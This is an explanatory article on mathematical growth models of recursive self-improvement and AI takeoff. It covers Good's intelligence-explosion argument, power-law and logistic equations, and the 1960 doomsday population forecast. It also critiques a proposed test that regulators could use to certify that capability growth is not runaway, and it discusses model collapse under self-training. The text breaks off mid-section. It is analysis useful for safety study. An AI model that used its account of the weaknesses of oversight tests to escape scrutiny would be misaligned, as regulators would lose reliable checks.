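# Growth models of recursive self-improvement in AI, and what they say about takeoff

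## What recursive self-improvement means and how takeoff is defined

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that makes later AI systems more capable. Humans may still do most of that research, a little of it, or none. Unlike improvements to most products, an improvement to an AI system may also make it better at AI research, so progress can feed on itself. Since the 1980s, computer scientists and economists have built growth models to work out whether this feedback dies out, speeds progress up by a fixed amount, or keeps accelerating it.

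### The loop and its inputs

Suppose a company that trains large language models uses its current model to help improve the next one. An engineer has the model rewrite the training code so that the chips spend less time idle. A colleague has it run two hundred small experiments on the training method, and one variant reaches the usual quality with a third less computation. The company uses both changes in its next training run, which produces a more capable model on the same chips. The new model takes over this work, writing better code and running more informative experiments, which helps the company train a still more capable successor.

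Each part of recursive self-improvement has a precedent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists an AI system that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks (2016), another that found a faster way to multiply matrices (2022), and recent systems that help write the code for new AI and run experiments to improve it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. The paper focuses on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while a better chip requires years of manufacturing and construction.

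Much of what is called self-improvement is more modest than this. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study what the researchers call bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed external standard. For example, a model might revise a program until it passes a set of tests. They reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that also change the standard or the improvement process itself. They also grade loops by how much people still do. A person may review every change, only audit results that an automatic signal has already scored, or have no role at all.

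A model of the loop has to specify six inputs. Training compute is the computation used in the final training run, experimental compute is used for the trials before it, and inference compute is used to run AI systems as researchers. The other three inputs are data, researchers (human or AI), and algorithms, which are the methods a company uses to turn computation and data into a capable model.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures progress in algorithms by algorithmic efficiency, written A, which rises as the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. For example, it estimates that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by A, so a company that doubles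 its chips and triples its algorithmic efficiency has six times as much effective compute as before.

In the baseline model, researchers and AI systems together raise A. A and training compute together raise the capability of the next AI systems, which are then used in the research. The rest of the subject is largely about how strong each link is.

### Good's argument and the step he left out

The statistician I. J. Good published the classic argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The machines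 it designed could presumably design even better ones.

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on an unstated assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers identifies in *The Singularity* (2010). Let AI₁ be the first machine more intelligent than any human, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Good's argument requires AI₁ to produce an AI₂ that is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ, and AI₂ to produce an AI₃ that improves on AI₂ by at least δ. That follows only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, and nothing in Good's premises supports it.

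In his counterexample, a 10 percent increase in intelligence allows only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent in the one after, and so on. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good supposed, yet the infinite series of improvements compounds to a gain of about 21 percent. If each generation had instead improved by the full 10 percent, the twenty-fifth would have been more than ten times as intelligent as the original.

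The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems turn out not to be much better designers. Chalmers thinks the argument can survive in a weaker form. The proportionality needs to hold only for one class of systems, and only over the number of steps (a hundred, in his example) it takes to get from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman. This is a fair repair, but it makes the argument depend on an empirical question, whether improvements shrink over that range, and Good offered no measurements to answer it.

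It is also unclear what to measure. Chalmers points out that an argument of this sort that works on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic version of the first. Steady exponential growth that looks explosive on an ordinary scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one.

Two measures of AI capability recur in the recent literature. The time horizon, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. A model that goes from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks has doubled its time horizon. A rise of ten ECI points cannot be expressed as a ratio in this way, because the index has no natural zero, so progress could accelerate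 on one scale and look steady on the other. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI for their calibration but acknowledge that both measures have flaws.

Many modellers avoid the problem by tracking algorithmic efficiency, which is measured in units of compute. As Ord observes, they then model growth in the supply of AI labour and leave out growth in intelligence itself.

### From Good to growth theory

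Good did not write down any equations. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, did so in 1985, for a world in which AIs work as researchers and run on the ever faster computers they help to design. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil later wrote their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" from 2001 on, treated Good's problem as one of returns on investment. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) asked how much extra thinking power a system gains when it uses thinking power to improve itself. He quoted Anders Sandberg's survey of existing models, which found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". The models that filled this gap were mostly borrowed from the economics of growth. Charles Jones had published a model in 1995 in which new ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and Philippe Aghion and colleagues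 worked out in 2017 when automation could make economic growth explosive. Tom Davidson applied this kind of modelling to AI takeoff in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, work in the same tradition.

The economists' concept of elasticity closely fits the step missing from Good's argument. The elasticity of an output $Y$ with respect to an input $X$ is the percentage change in $Y$ caused by a one percent change in $X$ while the other inputs stay fixed, or $\partial \log Y / \partial \log X$.

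For RSI, the most important elasticity measures how the level of algorithmic efficiency affects the speed at which it improves. Suppose a lab's efficiency is 100 and rising by 10 a year, or 10 percent. With a constant elasticity ε and the same human staff and chips, doubling efficiency to 200 multiplies the yearly gain by $2^{\varepsilon}$.

| Elasticity | Yearly gain at 200 | Growth rate at 200 |
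|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 20 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 28.3 | 14.1% |

The lab makes larger absolute gains than before in every row, so its staff could truthfully report that AI was helping them improve AI faster. But the growth rate rises only if the elasticity is above one. With an elasticity of 0.5, it has fallen and will keep falling.

### Four things that often run together

*Feedback* means that what a system produces today becomes an input to the system tomorrow. It is common in technology. Chan and colleagues give the example of better computer chips, which power better tools for designing chips. Cunningham and colleagues remark that if RSI meant any technology that contributes to its own improvement, the label would fit almost everything since the dawn of humanity.

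*Full automation of AI research* concerns who does the work. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold at the point where AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost. They call this "automatability" because a company may still employ people after that point, either because adoption is slow or because regulators require it. Some authors reserve "RSI" for AI development that has reached this threshold. Ord uses the term for the whole range, from humans doing nearly everything to humans doing nothing, and includes cases where the gains soon fade. The broad definition has the advantage of not assuming what the models are meant to find out.

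*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that the growth rate keeps rising while the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed, as in the lab above with an elasticity of 1.5. Automation is not sufficient for this, although Good in effect treated it as such, because a fully automated lab could still go through Chalmers's shrinking series. Acceleration is also possible without full automation, if AI systems do enough of the work for the growth rate to rise while a constant human staff does the rest. Acceleration may also stop if a scarce input becomes a bottleneck and elasticities fall, which would make the episode a growth spurt.

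*Infinite growth* means that, in certain equations, the quantity A passes every finite level before some definite date. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this case. Most writers use the term more loosely. For Chan and colleagues it means a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and Ord speaks of "rapidly escalating AI capabilities". The looser sense, a rapid escalation of capability driven by self-sustaining acceleration, is the more useful default unless an author explicitly means infinite growth. A software intelligence explosion is an escalation driven by better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips unchanged.

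A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can describe a long stretch of real growth well and then stop fitting before that date, much as an exponential describes the early spread of a population that later runs out of food. Critics sometimes treat the infinity as a refutation because nothing physical grows without bound, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it would literally happen. The harder question is how far up the curve the model continues to fit.

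### How fast is a takeoff?

Takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as human experts to AI far more capable than they are, and its speed is measured by how long this takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known scale in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. On this scale, a six-month takeoff is moderate, though most people would find it alarmingly fast.

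Bostrom also proposed that the rate of change in intelligence equals "optimization power" (the effort going into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). The online reading guide *Superintelligence 6* reproduces this formula. Good's argument addresses optimization power but leaves out the step concerning recalcitrance.

Applying Bostrom's categories requires deciding when takeoff begins and ends, and people disagree about both. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that needs only economic statistics. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. At 3 percent growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Even Christiano's slow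 takeoff therefore involves growth far outside modern experience. It counts as slow because several years of an obviously transformed economy give warning before the most extreme year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, working for the research group AI Impacts, used estimates of world output back to prehistory to check whether a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense has happened before. He looked for times when output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The estimates for such dates are sparse, especially for the earlier period. Taken at face value, they suggest that fast takeoffs are very rare but not unprecedented.

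His test can also classify a takeoff as slow when few people would describe it that way. The LessWrong page *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching total human output to producing three times as much. Four years before AI matches human output, it produces about 1 percent as much as humans. AI alone therefore nearly doubles total output over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest. The takeoff counts as slow even though AI grows from about 1 percent of the economy to three quarters of it in five years.

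World output may also be the wrong measure of takeoff. It responds to AI only after firms have adopted the technology and regulators have allowed it, so capabilities inside a laboratory could advance a long way before the statistics show it. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, instead measures takeoff by AI's capabilities, as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Because this period starts well before AI matches human experts in every field, the same sequence of events can give a takeoff of several years on Davidson's definition and of a few months on one that starts at human level.

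## The basic growth equation and when it stays bounded

The simplest growth model takes the elasticity from the example of the lab and assumes that it never changes. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, or some other measure of what an AI system can do. Its speed of improvement is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

where k sets the pace and p, the feedback exponent, is the elasticity. (Ord writes the exponent as r.) The human staff and the stock of chips stay constant and are part of k. In the economists' models p has components of its own, because extra AI labour raises it and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it, but the behaviour of the equation depends only on the total.

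### Three exponents compared

Dividing both sides by $A^p$ and integrating gives, for any p other than one,

$$A(t) = \left[A_0^{1-p} + (1-p)kt\right]^{1/(1-p)}$$

and for p = 1 the familiar exponential $A_0e^{kt}$. Take a starting level of 1 and k = 1 per year, so that all the curves set off at the same speed.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
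| 1.99 | 3.98 | 7.32 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

The doubling times explain the last column. With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 years, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29, each about 71 percent as long as the one before. Infinitely many of these intervals add up to exactly two years. Chalmers's counterexample to Good also has shrinking terms with a finite sum, but there the sum is the total gain rather than the time taken. With p = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 years, and with p = 0.5, each takes 41 percent longer than the last.

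At p = 0, there is no feedback and A grows linearly. When p is negative, progress makes further progress slower, and at p = −1 A grows only as the square root of time. For any p at or below one, A is finite at every date but eventually passes any given level.

When p is above one, the curve reaches infinity at

$$t^* = \frac{A_0^{1-p}}{k(p-1)}.$$

Doubling k halves the time a curve takes to reach any given level. A curve with p = 1 still doesn't reach infinity in finite time, because whether that happens depends only on the exponent p.

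When p is close to one, however, its effect takes a long time to show. After ten years, p = 0.99 gives a level of about 13,800, p = 1 gives 22,000 and p = 1.01 gives 37,600. The curve for p = 1.01 reaches infinity, but only after a hundred years. Economists call p = 1 a knife-edge because an exponent drawn at random would almost never equal exactly one. In a decade of real data, though, exponents just above and just below one would be fairly hard to tell apart.

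### The general condition

Nothing obliges AI progress to follow a power law. Ord therefore considers the broader equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function of the current level. Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from $A_0$ to infinity takes

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}.$$

Growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date, if two conditions hold. First, f must be positive at every level from $A_0$ upwards, since growth stops at any level where f is zero. Second, the integral must converge. For the power law with $A_0 = k = 1$, the integral is 1/(p − 1) when p is above one, which gives the two years in the table, and it diverges when p is one or less.

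Super-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential curve, requires less than this. It needs only f to stay positive and f(A)/A, the growth rate, to rise beyond every bound as A increases. Within the family of power laws the two properties always come together, which makes it easy to treat them as one. Ord's example of growth with the first property and not the second is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A.$$

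Write u for log A. The equation becomes du/dt = u, so the logarithm of A grows exponentially and A itself grows as $A_0^{e^t}$, a double exponential. From a starting level of 2 it reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 27 million billion after four. It is never infinite. (It also needs a start above 1, where log A is zero and nothing would move.)

The same substitution, u = log A, turns dA/dt = A(log A)^q into du/dt = u^q, which is the original power law applied to the logarithm. With q = 2, A reaches infinity after 1.44 years from a start of 2. With q = ½, growth is super-exponential but slower than the double exponential. Ord's example of monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent is of this kind. If that pattern continued, A would grow as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with t in months, and stay finite for ever. Rising growth rates therefore don't always lead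 to infinity in finite time, as they do under a power law.

A measured elasticity above one is therefore inconclusive. If the speed of improvement is A log A, its elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which is always above one but falls towards it as A grows, and A stays finite at all times. If the elasticity stays above some fixed number greater than one, such as 1.1, A does reach infinity in finite time. Whether it stays there depends on its values at levels that no lab has reached. Ord likewise concludes that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of f, though he still counts an elasticity above one as some evidence for an explosion.

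Singular curves also differ in how much warning they give. If dA/dt = $e^A$ and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity after about 0.37 years, or 134 days. It reaches 10 only 24 minutes before that.

Ord suggests a case that falls between exponential and singular growth, in which A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil had earlier favoured A log A for the same reason, and because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In these continuous equations, the region between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and slight diminishing returns would push a process out of it. Ord finds that the region widens greatly when improvements arrive in separate cycles.

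### Ceilings

Exponential growth in nature ends when something runs short. The standard way to represent this multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of room still left below a ceiling K:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right).$$

Far below K the bracket is close to one and growth is almost exponential. To solve the equation, note that 1/[A(1 − A/K)] equals 1/A + 1/(K − A). Integrating both parts shows that log[A/(K − A)] rises in a straight line, at k per year. The ratio of the level reached to the room left therefore grows exponentially, and rearranging gives the S-shaped logistic curve

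$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1 + (K/A_0 - 1)e^{-kt}}.$$

With a ceiling of 1,000 and the same starting value as before, A is 129 after five years, compared with 148 without the ceiling. After seven years it is 523 compared with 1,097, and after ten it is 957 compared with 22,026.

A ceiling of this kind rules out singular growth whatever the exponent, because f falls to zero at K and the positivity condition fails. But it may barely change the part of the curve that people worry about. With p = 1.5, the same bracket and a ceiling of one million, A passes 500,000 after 1.999 years and 990,000 about a day and a half after the date on which the version without a ceiling reaches infinity. The growth rate keeps rising until A reaches a third of the ceiling.

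If the ceiling is 4 instead, the growth rate starts at 75 percent a year, peaks at 77 percent and then declines, which no one would call an explosion. Takeoff depends on how far the ceiling lies above the starting point.

The first possible ceiling Ord lists is intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game if its opponent started with an overwhelming advantage, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Resources are also limited, since the Solar System has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and expansion beyond it would be slow. The other ceilings may be much closer. The best possible silicon chip could fall far short of what physics allows for a given amount of matter and energy, and the best possible neural network could fall far short of the best use of a given chip. Training data may lack information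 about whole areas of skill, particularly things people do not put into words. The first AI in the series may also have defects that stall the process before any of these limits apply.

Nobody has measured how far away these ceilings are. Still, the list undermines an assumption Ord criticises, that an intelligence explosion could only end at the limits of intelligence and so its result can be modelled as an all-knowing, perfectly rational agent. Two explosions could stop at different levels. Growth may also run into a limit on its speed instead of the level it reaches. If dA/dt has a maximum, the curve settles into a straight line, and if the proportional growth rate has a maximum, it settles into an exponential.

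### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Biologists have fitted logistic curves to populations of fruit flies in milk bottles, where crowding slows growth. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot argued in *Science* that human populations might instead grow faster as they get larger, because people communicate and form coalitions that help them overcome their environment. They modeled the growth rate per person as a positive power of the population N, so total growth was proportional to N raised to an exponent above one. They fitted this model to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958.

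The best fit was

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

with t in years AD. It corresponds to p ≈ 2, where each doubling takes half of the time that remains. The typical deviation from the data was about 7 percent. The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026, and the title of the article named the day as Friday the 13th, although the statistical uncertainty was five and a half years either way. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, it was also von Foerster's 115th birthday. The magazine Time reported in 1960 that he did not really believe in an infinite population. His practical proposal was a "peoplo-stat", a control on birth rates that would hold the population steady.

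For three decades the curve predicted world population well. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) notes that in the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many demographers' projections, and Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Accounts differ slightly on when it failed. IBTimes UK puts the departure around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, and *End of the world in 2026?* places the break around 2000. The formula gives more than 200 billion people for the start of 2026, while *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* puts the actual figure at about 8.3 billion.

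The mechanism failed much earlier than the forecast. In the same article, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the highest growth rate in human history to the early 1960s, just after the paper came out. The curve implied growth of only 1.5 percent a year in 1960, less than the real rate, so the population could run ahead of the curve for years while its own growth was already slowing. The implied rate pulled away from the real one only later, reaching 3 percent by 1994. Checked against population totals, the forecast would have looked accurate for about thirty years after growth had stopped accelerating.

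Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that medicine, hygiene and better food supplies had driven population growth by keeping more children alive. Once mortality fell, families chose to have fewer children, and contraception and the move to cities reinforced the change. The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, and the United Nations projects that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, the economist Javier Birchenall thinks the mathematics was sound and the error was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a universal law.

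The 1960 article gave little explanation of why p should be close to two. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived that value from two assumptions. The first is that technology is nonrival, so any number of people can use an idea at once. A larger population produces more ideas and everyone benefits from all of them, which makes the growth rate of technology proportional to N. The second, from Malthus, is that technology determines how many people the land can feed. Population growth soon consumes any rise in income, as Collins (2013) explains in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, so population grows in step with technology. The growth rate of N is therefore proportional to N, and dN/dt is proportional to $N^2$.

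Kremer tested this on population estimates reaching back a million years and found that it held over most of history. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations had advanced faster. The comparison is better evidence than a close fit to one curve because it bears directly on the mechanism. His model also shows that the feedback depends on people having more children as their incomes rise. When they stop doing so, better technology no longer increases the population, and the square disappears from the equation even if more people still mean more ideas.

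*1960* (Alexander, 2019) connects this history to AI. If money can buy machines that do research, technology could again multiply the number of researchers without waiting for people to be born. That would repair the link that broke, but the other links could still fail, and the population data up to 1960 gave no sign of which link would break first.

### The choice of scale

Unlike population, which is a count of people, the capability of an AI system has no natural unit, and the exponent depends on which unit a modeller picks.

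Ord uses chess ratings as an example. In the model behind them, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 50 Elo points every year, its rating grows linearly while its strength grows exponentially, by 33 percent a year. Both descriptions are correct, and there is no reason within chess to prefer either one.

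Let B = log A. If dA/dt = kA, then dB/dt = k, so the exponent in the growth equation is one for A but zero for B. Whether growth is super-exponential also depends on the scale. If dA/dt is proportional to A log A, then A grows as a double exponential, while log A grows as an ordinary exponential.

A singularity does survive a change of measure. If A goes to infinity at some date, log A goes to infinity on the same date. Ord calls two measures "similar" when unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other, and a process that is singular on one measure is singular on every similar one. Whether growth is exponential or accelerating can change from one similar measure to another.

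Measures that are not similar can disagree even about this. Suppose an AI system fails on 10 percent of its attempts at some task, and its developers cut the failure rate by one percentage point a month. The average number of attempts per failure starts at 10. It is 20 after five months, 100 after nine, and infinite after ten. Call this average A, and the steady decline in errors becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 0.01A^2$$

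with time in months. That is the power law with p = 2, the exponent that von Foerster found for world population. Yet all that happens at the end is that the system gets everything right. Its reliability has reached 100 percent, and on that scale the whole history is a straight line.

Ord compares such cases to the first mathematical description of a black hole, in 1916. It contained a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that this came from the choice of coordinates. Ord considers METR's time horizon somewhat like a time between failures, so an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer tasks tested. The system could still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system could solve harder problems with less computation.

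Effective compute has a related weakness. Much recent progress has come from training on problems where a program can check the answer, and Ord doubts that current methods would work where no such check exists, even with unlimited computation. So a singularity in effective compute could still leave an AI system below human level at some kinds of work. This is a serious qualification for models that track algorithmic efficiency.

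### A proposed test for runaway growth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn the blow-up condition into something that an AI company or a regulator could check. They write capability as I and its speed of improvement as a product,

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \Phi(I)\,\Psi$$

where Φ represents the effect of capability on further improvement and Ψ the contribution of resources. Ψ cannot exceed the rate at which a facility can process information, which they set by whichever is scarcest of usable power, memory bandwidth and the bandwidth for moving data in and out. The bound from power uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that puts a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit.

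To run the test, an analyst combines a system's errors on a set of benchmarks into a single figure for I and computes how fast I rises in each period. The analyst then plots the logarithm of that speed against the logarithm of I within a moving window. The slope is an estimate of p. Jafari and colleagues count a slope above one as evidence for a runaway regime if the excess is larger than the statistical error and power and bandwidth are not holding progress back.

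They claim that the estimated exponent does not depend on the scale, so that replacing I with aI + b leaves it unchanged. For a change of unit this is true. Multiplying I by a constant alters k and leaves p alone. For a shift of the zero point it is false, as a short calculation shows. Let dI/dt = I², so the true exponent is 2, and define J = I + 10. Then dJ/dt = (J − 10)², and the slope on logarithmic axes is

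$$\frac{d\log(dJ/dt)}{d\log J} = \frac{2J}{J-10}.$$

At J = 20 it is 4. The slope returns to 2 only as J becomes very large. In general, adding a constant c to the scale multiplies the measured exponent by (I + c)/I, and a negative c can push it below one. When I = 10 on the original scale, the test gives these results:

| True process | No shift | I + 10 | I − 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dI/dt = I² (singular) | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
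| dI/dt = I (exponential) | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |

An analyst using the middle scale would be alarmed by plain exponential growth, while one using the last scale would see nothing unusual in a process on its way to infinity. The shift does not affect whether the process reaches infinity, as Jafari and colleagues also state, but it does change the local slope.

The scale they recommend makes matters worse because it sets capability to zero at a chosen reference date. Just after that date, I is tiny while its speed is roughly constant, so the measured slope starts near zero for any smoothly improving system. The choice of reference date would therefore affect the test's result. The Epoch Capabilities Index also has an arbitrary zero, so it couldn't be used directly in such a test either.

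If the data fail to show that p exceeds one, Jafari and colleagues count this towards a certificate of safety, provided that the resource bounds also hold. But a short or noisy record will usually fail to show anything, so poor measurement makes the certificate easier to obtain. Suppose the noise in the logarithm of speed is as large as the spread in the logarithm of capability. By their sample-size formula, detecting an exponent of 1.2 with 80 percent probability at the 5 percent significance level then takes about 155 effective observations, or nearly thirteen years of monthly data. A sound certificate would need the upper end of the confidence interval for p to lie below one, on a scale with a justified zero, and even that would cover only the range of capability in the data.

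One of their worked cases also appears to be wrong. They let capital, and with it computing power, grow to infinity by a finite date, and conclude that capability stays finite as long as its own exponent p is at most one. A counterexample is dI/dt = I/(2 − t), where the multiplier 1/(2 − t) represents the exploding resources. The exponent is exactly one, but the solution, $2I_0/(2-t)$, goes to infinity at t = 2. Their theorem against blow-up doesn't apply here because it assumes a bounded multiplier. No real stock of capital would grow this way, but the case shows that p ≤ 1 doesn't guarantee finite capability when the inputs themselves become infinite.

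Limits on electricity are the most practical part of the framework, but they guarantee less than the paper's summary suggests. A fixed cap on power puts a maximum on Ψ. Jafari and colleagues prove that this prevents a singularity if the integral of 1/Φ diverges, the opposite of the blow-up condition. If better algorithms get more out of every unit of energy and Φ grows as $I^{1.5}$, the integral converges and the theorem does not apply. With Ψ held at 1 per year, this is the earlier equation whose solution reaches infinity after two years. If halving the power also halves Ψ, the singularity comes after four years instead. To prevent it, the operator would have to tighten the limit as capability rose. If Ψ fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{I}$, dI/dt would be proportional to I and growth would be exponential.

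## Models that learn from their own output

The growth equation takes improvement as given, without showing how a system could get better by using what it already has. The smallest loop in which to study this contains a single model. A company trains a language model on human writing, generates a large body of text with it, trains the next model on that text, and repeats. Because the process moves in steps, a repeated map describes it better than a differential equation:

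$$x_{t+1} = G(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the model after t rounds, and G is one round of generating and training.

A fixed point is a state that G leaves unchanged. It is stable if the process returns to it after a small push. The map G(x) = 0.5x + 1 has a fixed point at 2, and starting from 3 it gives 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, halving the distance to 2 each time. The map G(x) = 1.5x − 1 has the same fixed point, but starting from 2.1 it gives 2.15, 2.225 and 2.34, moving further away each time. The two maps behave differently because of their slopes at the fixed point. Small errors die out if the slope is between −1 and 1, and grow if it is steeper.

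Pure self-training is exactly on the boundary between moving a model towards the truth and moving it away. A language model learns to reproduce the frequencies in its training data. If the data are an unlimited sample of its own output, it already reproduces those frequencies, so the next model is a copy and every state is a fixed point. With a limited sample, each round adds a small error that no later round corrects.

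### A bell curve that shrinks

The simplest example uses a normal distribution as the model. Draw n numbers from a normal distribution with variance $v_0$, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n numbers from the fit, and repeat. The standard fit (maximum likelihood) estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean. The sample mean is by construction the point closest to the sample, so this estimate is too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t rounds the expected variance is

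$$E[v_t] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t v_0.$$

With n = 100, about 37 percent of the variance is left after 100 rounds and less than 1 percent after 500. With n = 10,000, 99 percent is left after 100 rounds. The mean also drifts, because each sample's average differs slightly from the mean of the distribution it was drawn from. The expected squared drift approaches $v_0$, so the distribution shrinks to a single point that typically lies about one original standard deviation from the true mean.

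Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at $v_0$, but the distribution still collapses. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, and multiplying by such factors repeatedly shrinks the variance in a typical run. For example, a factor of 1.5 followed by a factor of 0.5 leaves 75 percent. A few runs with enormous variance keep the average at $v_0$. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected standard deviation falls geometrically in this version. With n = 100, about 78 percent of it remains after 100 rounds and 8 percent after 1,000.

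Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, derives the same factor for data that fall into categories, such as words, rather than a normal distribution. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random draws differ, is multiplied by 1 − 1/N on average in each round, where N is the number of samples used. Rare categories disappear first. A word with a frequency of one in a thousand has a 90 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and once it disappears, no later model in the chain can recover it.

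### What keeps the loop stable

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this decline model collapse, and *Nature* published their study in 2024. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) summarises their finding as follows: a model trained repeatedly on its own output gradually forgets the original distribution and ends up producing uniform, often meaningless material.

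Real data give the map from one round's gap to the next a slope below one, where the gap is the distance between the model and the truth. Suppose a share a of each round's data is real, samples are unlimited, and the model can represent any mixture. The gap is then multiplied by 1 − a each round, so with 10 percent real data it falls to a tenth after 22 rounds. Actual training also adds an error b each round. If these errors all point the same way, the gap settles at b/a, which for 10 percent real data is ten times the error of a single round. The loop is stable, but the model remains worse than one trained on real data alone.

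Bertrand and colleagues proved a stability condition for models that cannot represent the data perfectly. Let w be the number of synthetic examples per real one, and d the distance between the best achievable model and the data. Two further constants describe the training objective. L bounds how much its curvature varies between similar examples, and c measures how sharply it curves around its best point. If the first model is good enough, retraining is stable when

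$$w\left(1 + \frac{Ld}{c}\right) < \frac{1}{2}.$$

Even with d = 0, this condition requires more than two real examples per synthetic one. It is sufficient but not necessary: when d = 0 and samples are unlimited, each round multiplies the gap by w/(1 + w), which is below one for any w. In Bertrand and colleagues' experiment on images of faces, an equal mix of real and synthetic data gave about the same quality as real data, while purely synthetic training degraded the images.

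Much of the early work assumed that each round's data replace the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, let the data accumulate instead. They trained chains of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. In every setup, the error on test stories rose when the data were replaced and stayed level or fell when they accumulated. A model that generates molecular shapes behaved similarly over eight rounds. In a model that generates faces, however, the error still rose slowly with accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared.

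They also calculated the error for a chain of linear regressions. When data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set. Its noise enters the fit with a weight of 1/i and adds 1/i² to the squared error. If each round instead uses a purely synthetic set that has grown to the same size, the addition is 1/i. Taking the first model's error as the unit, the sums are approximately these:

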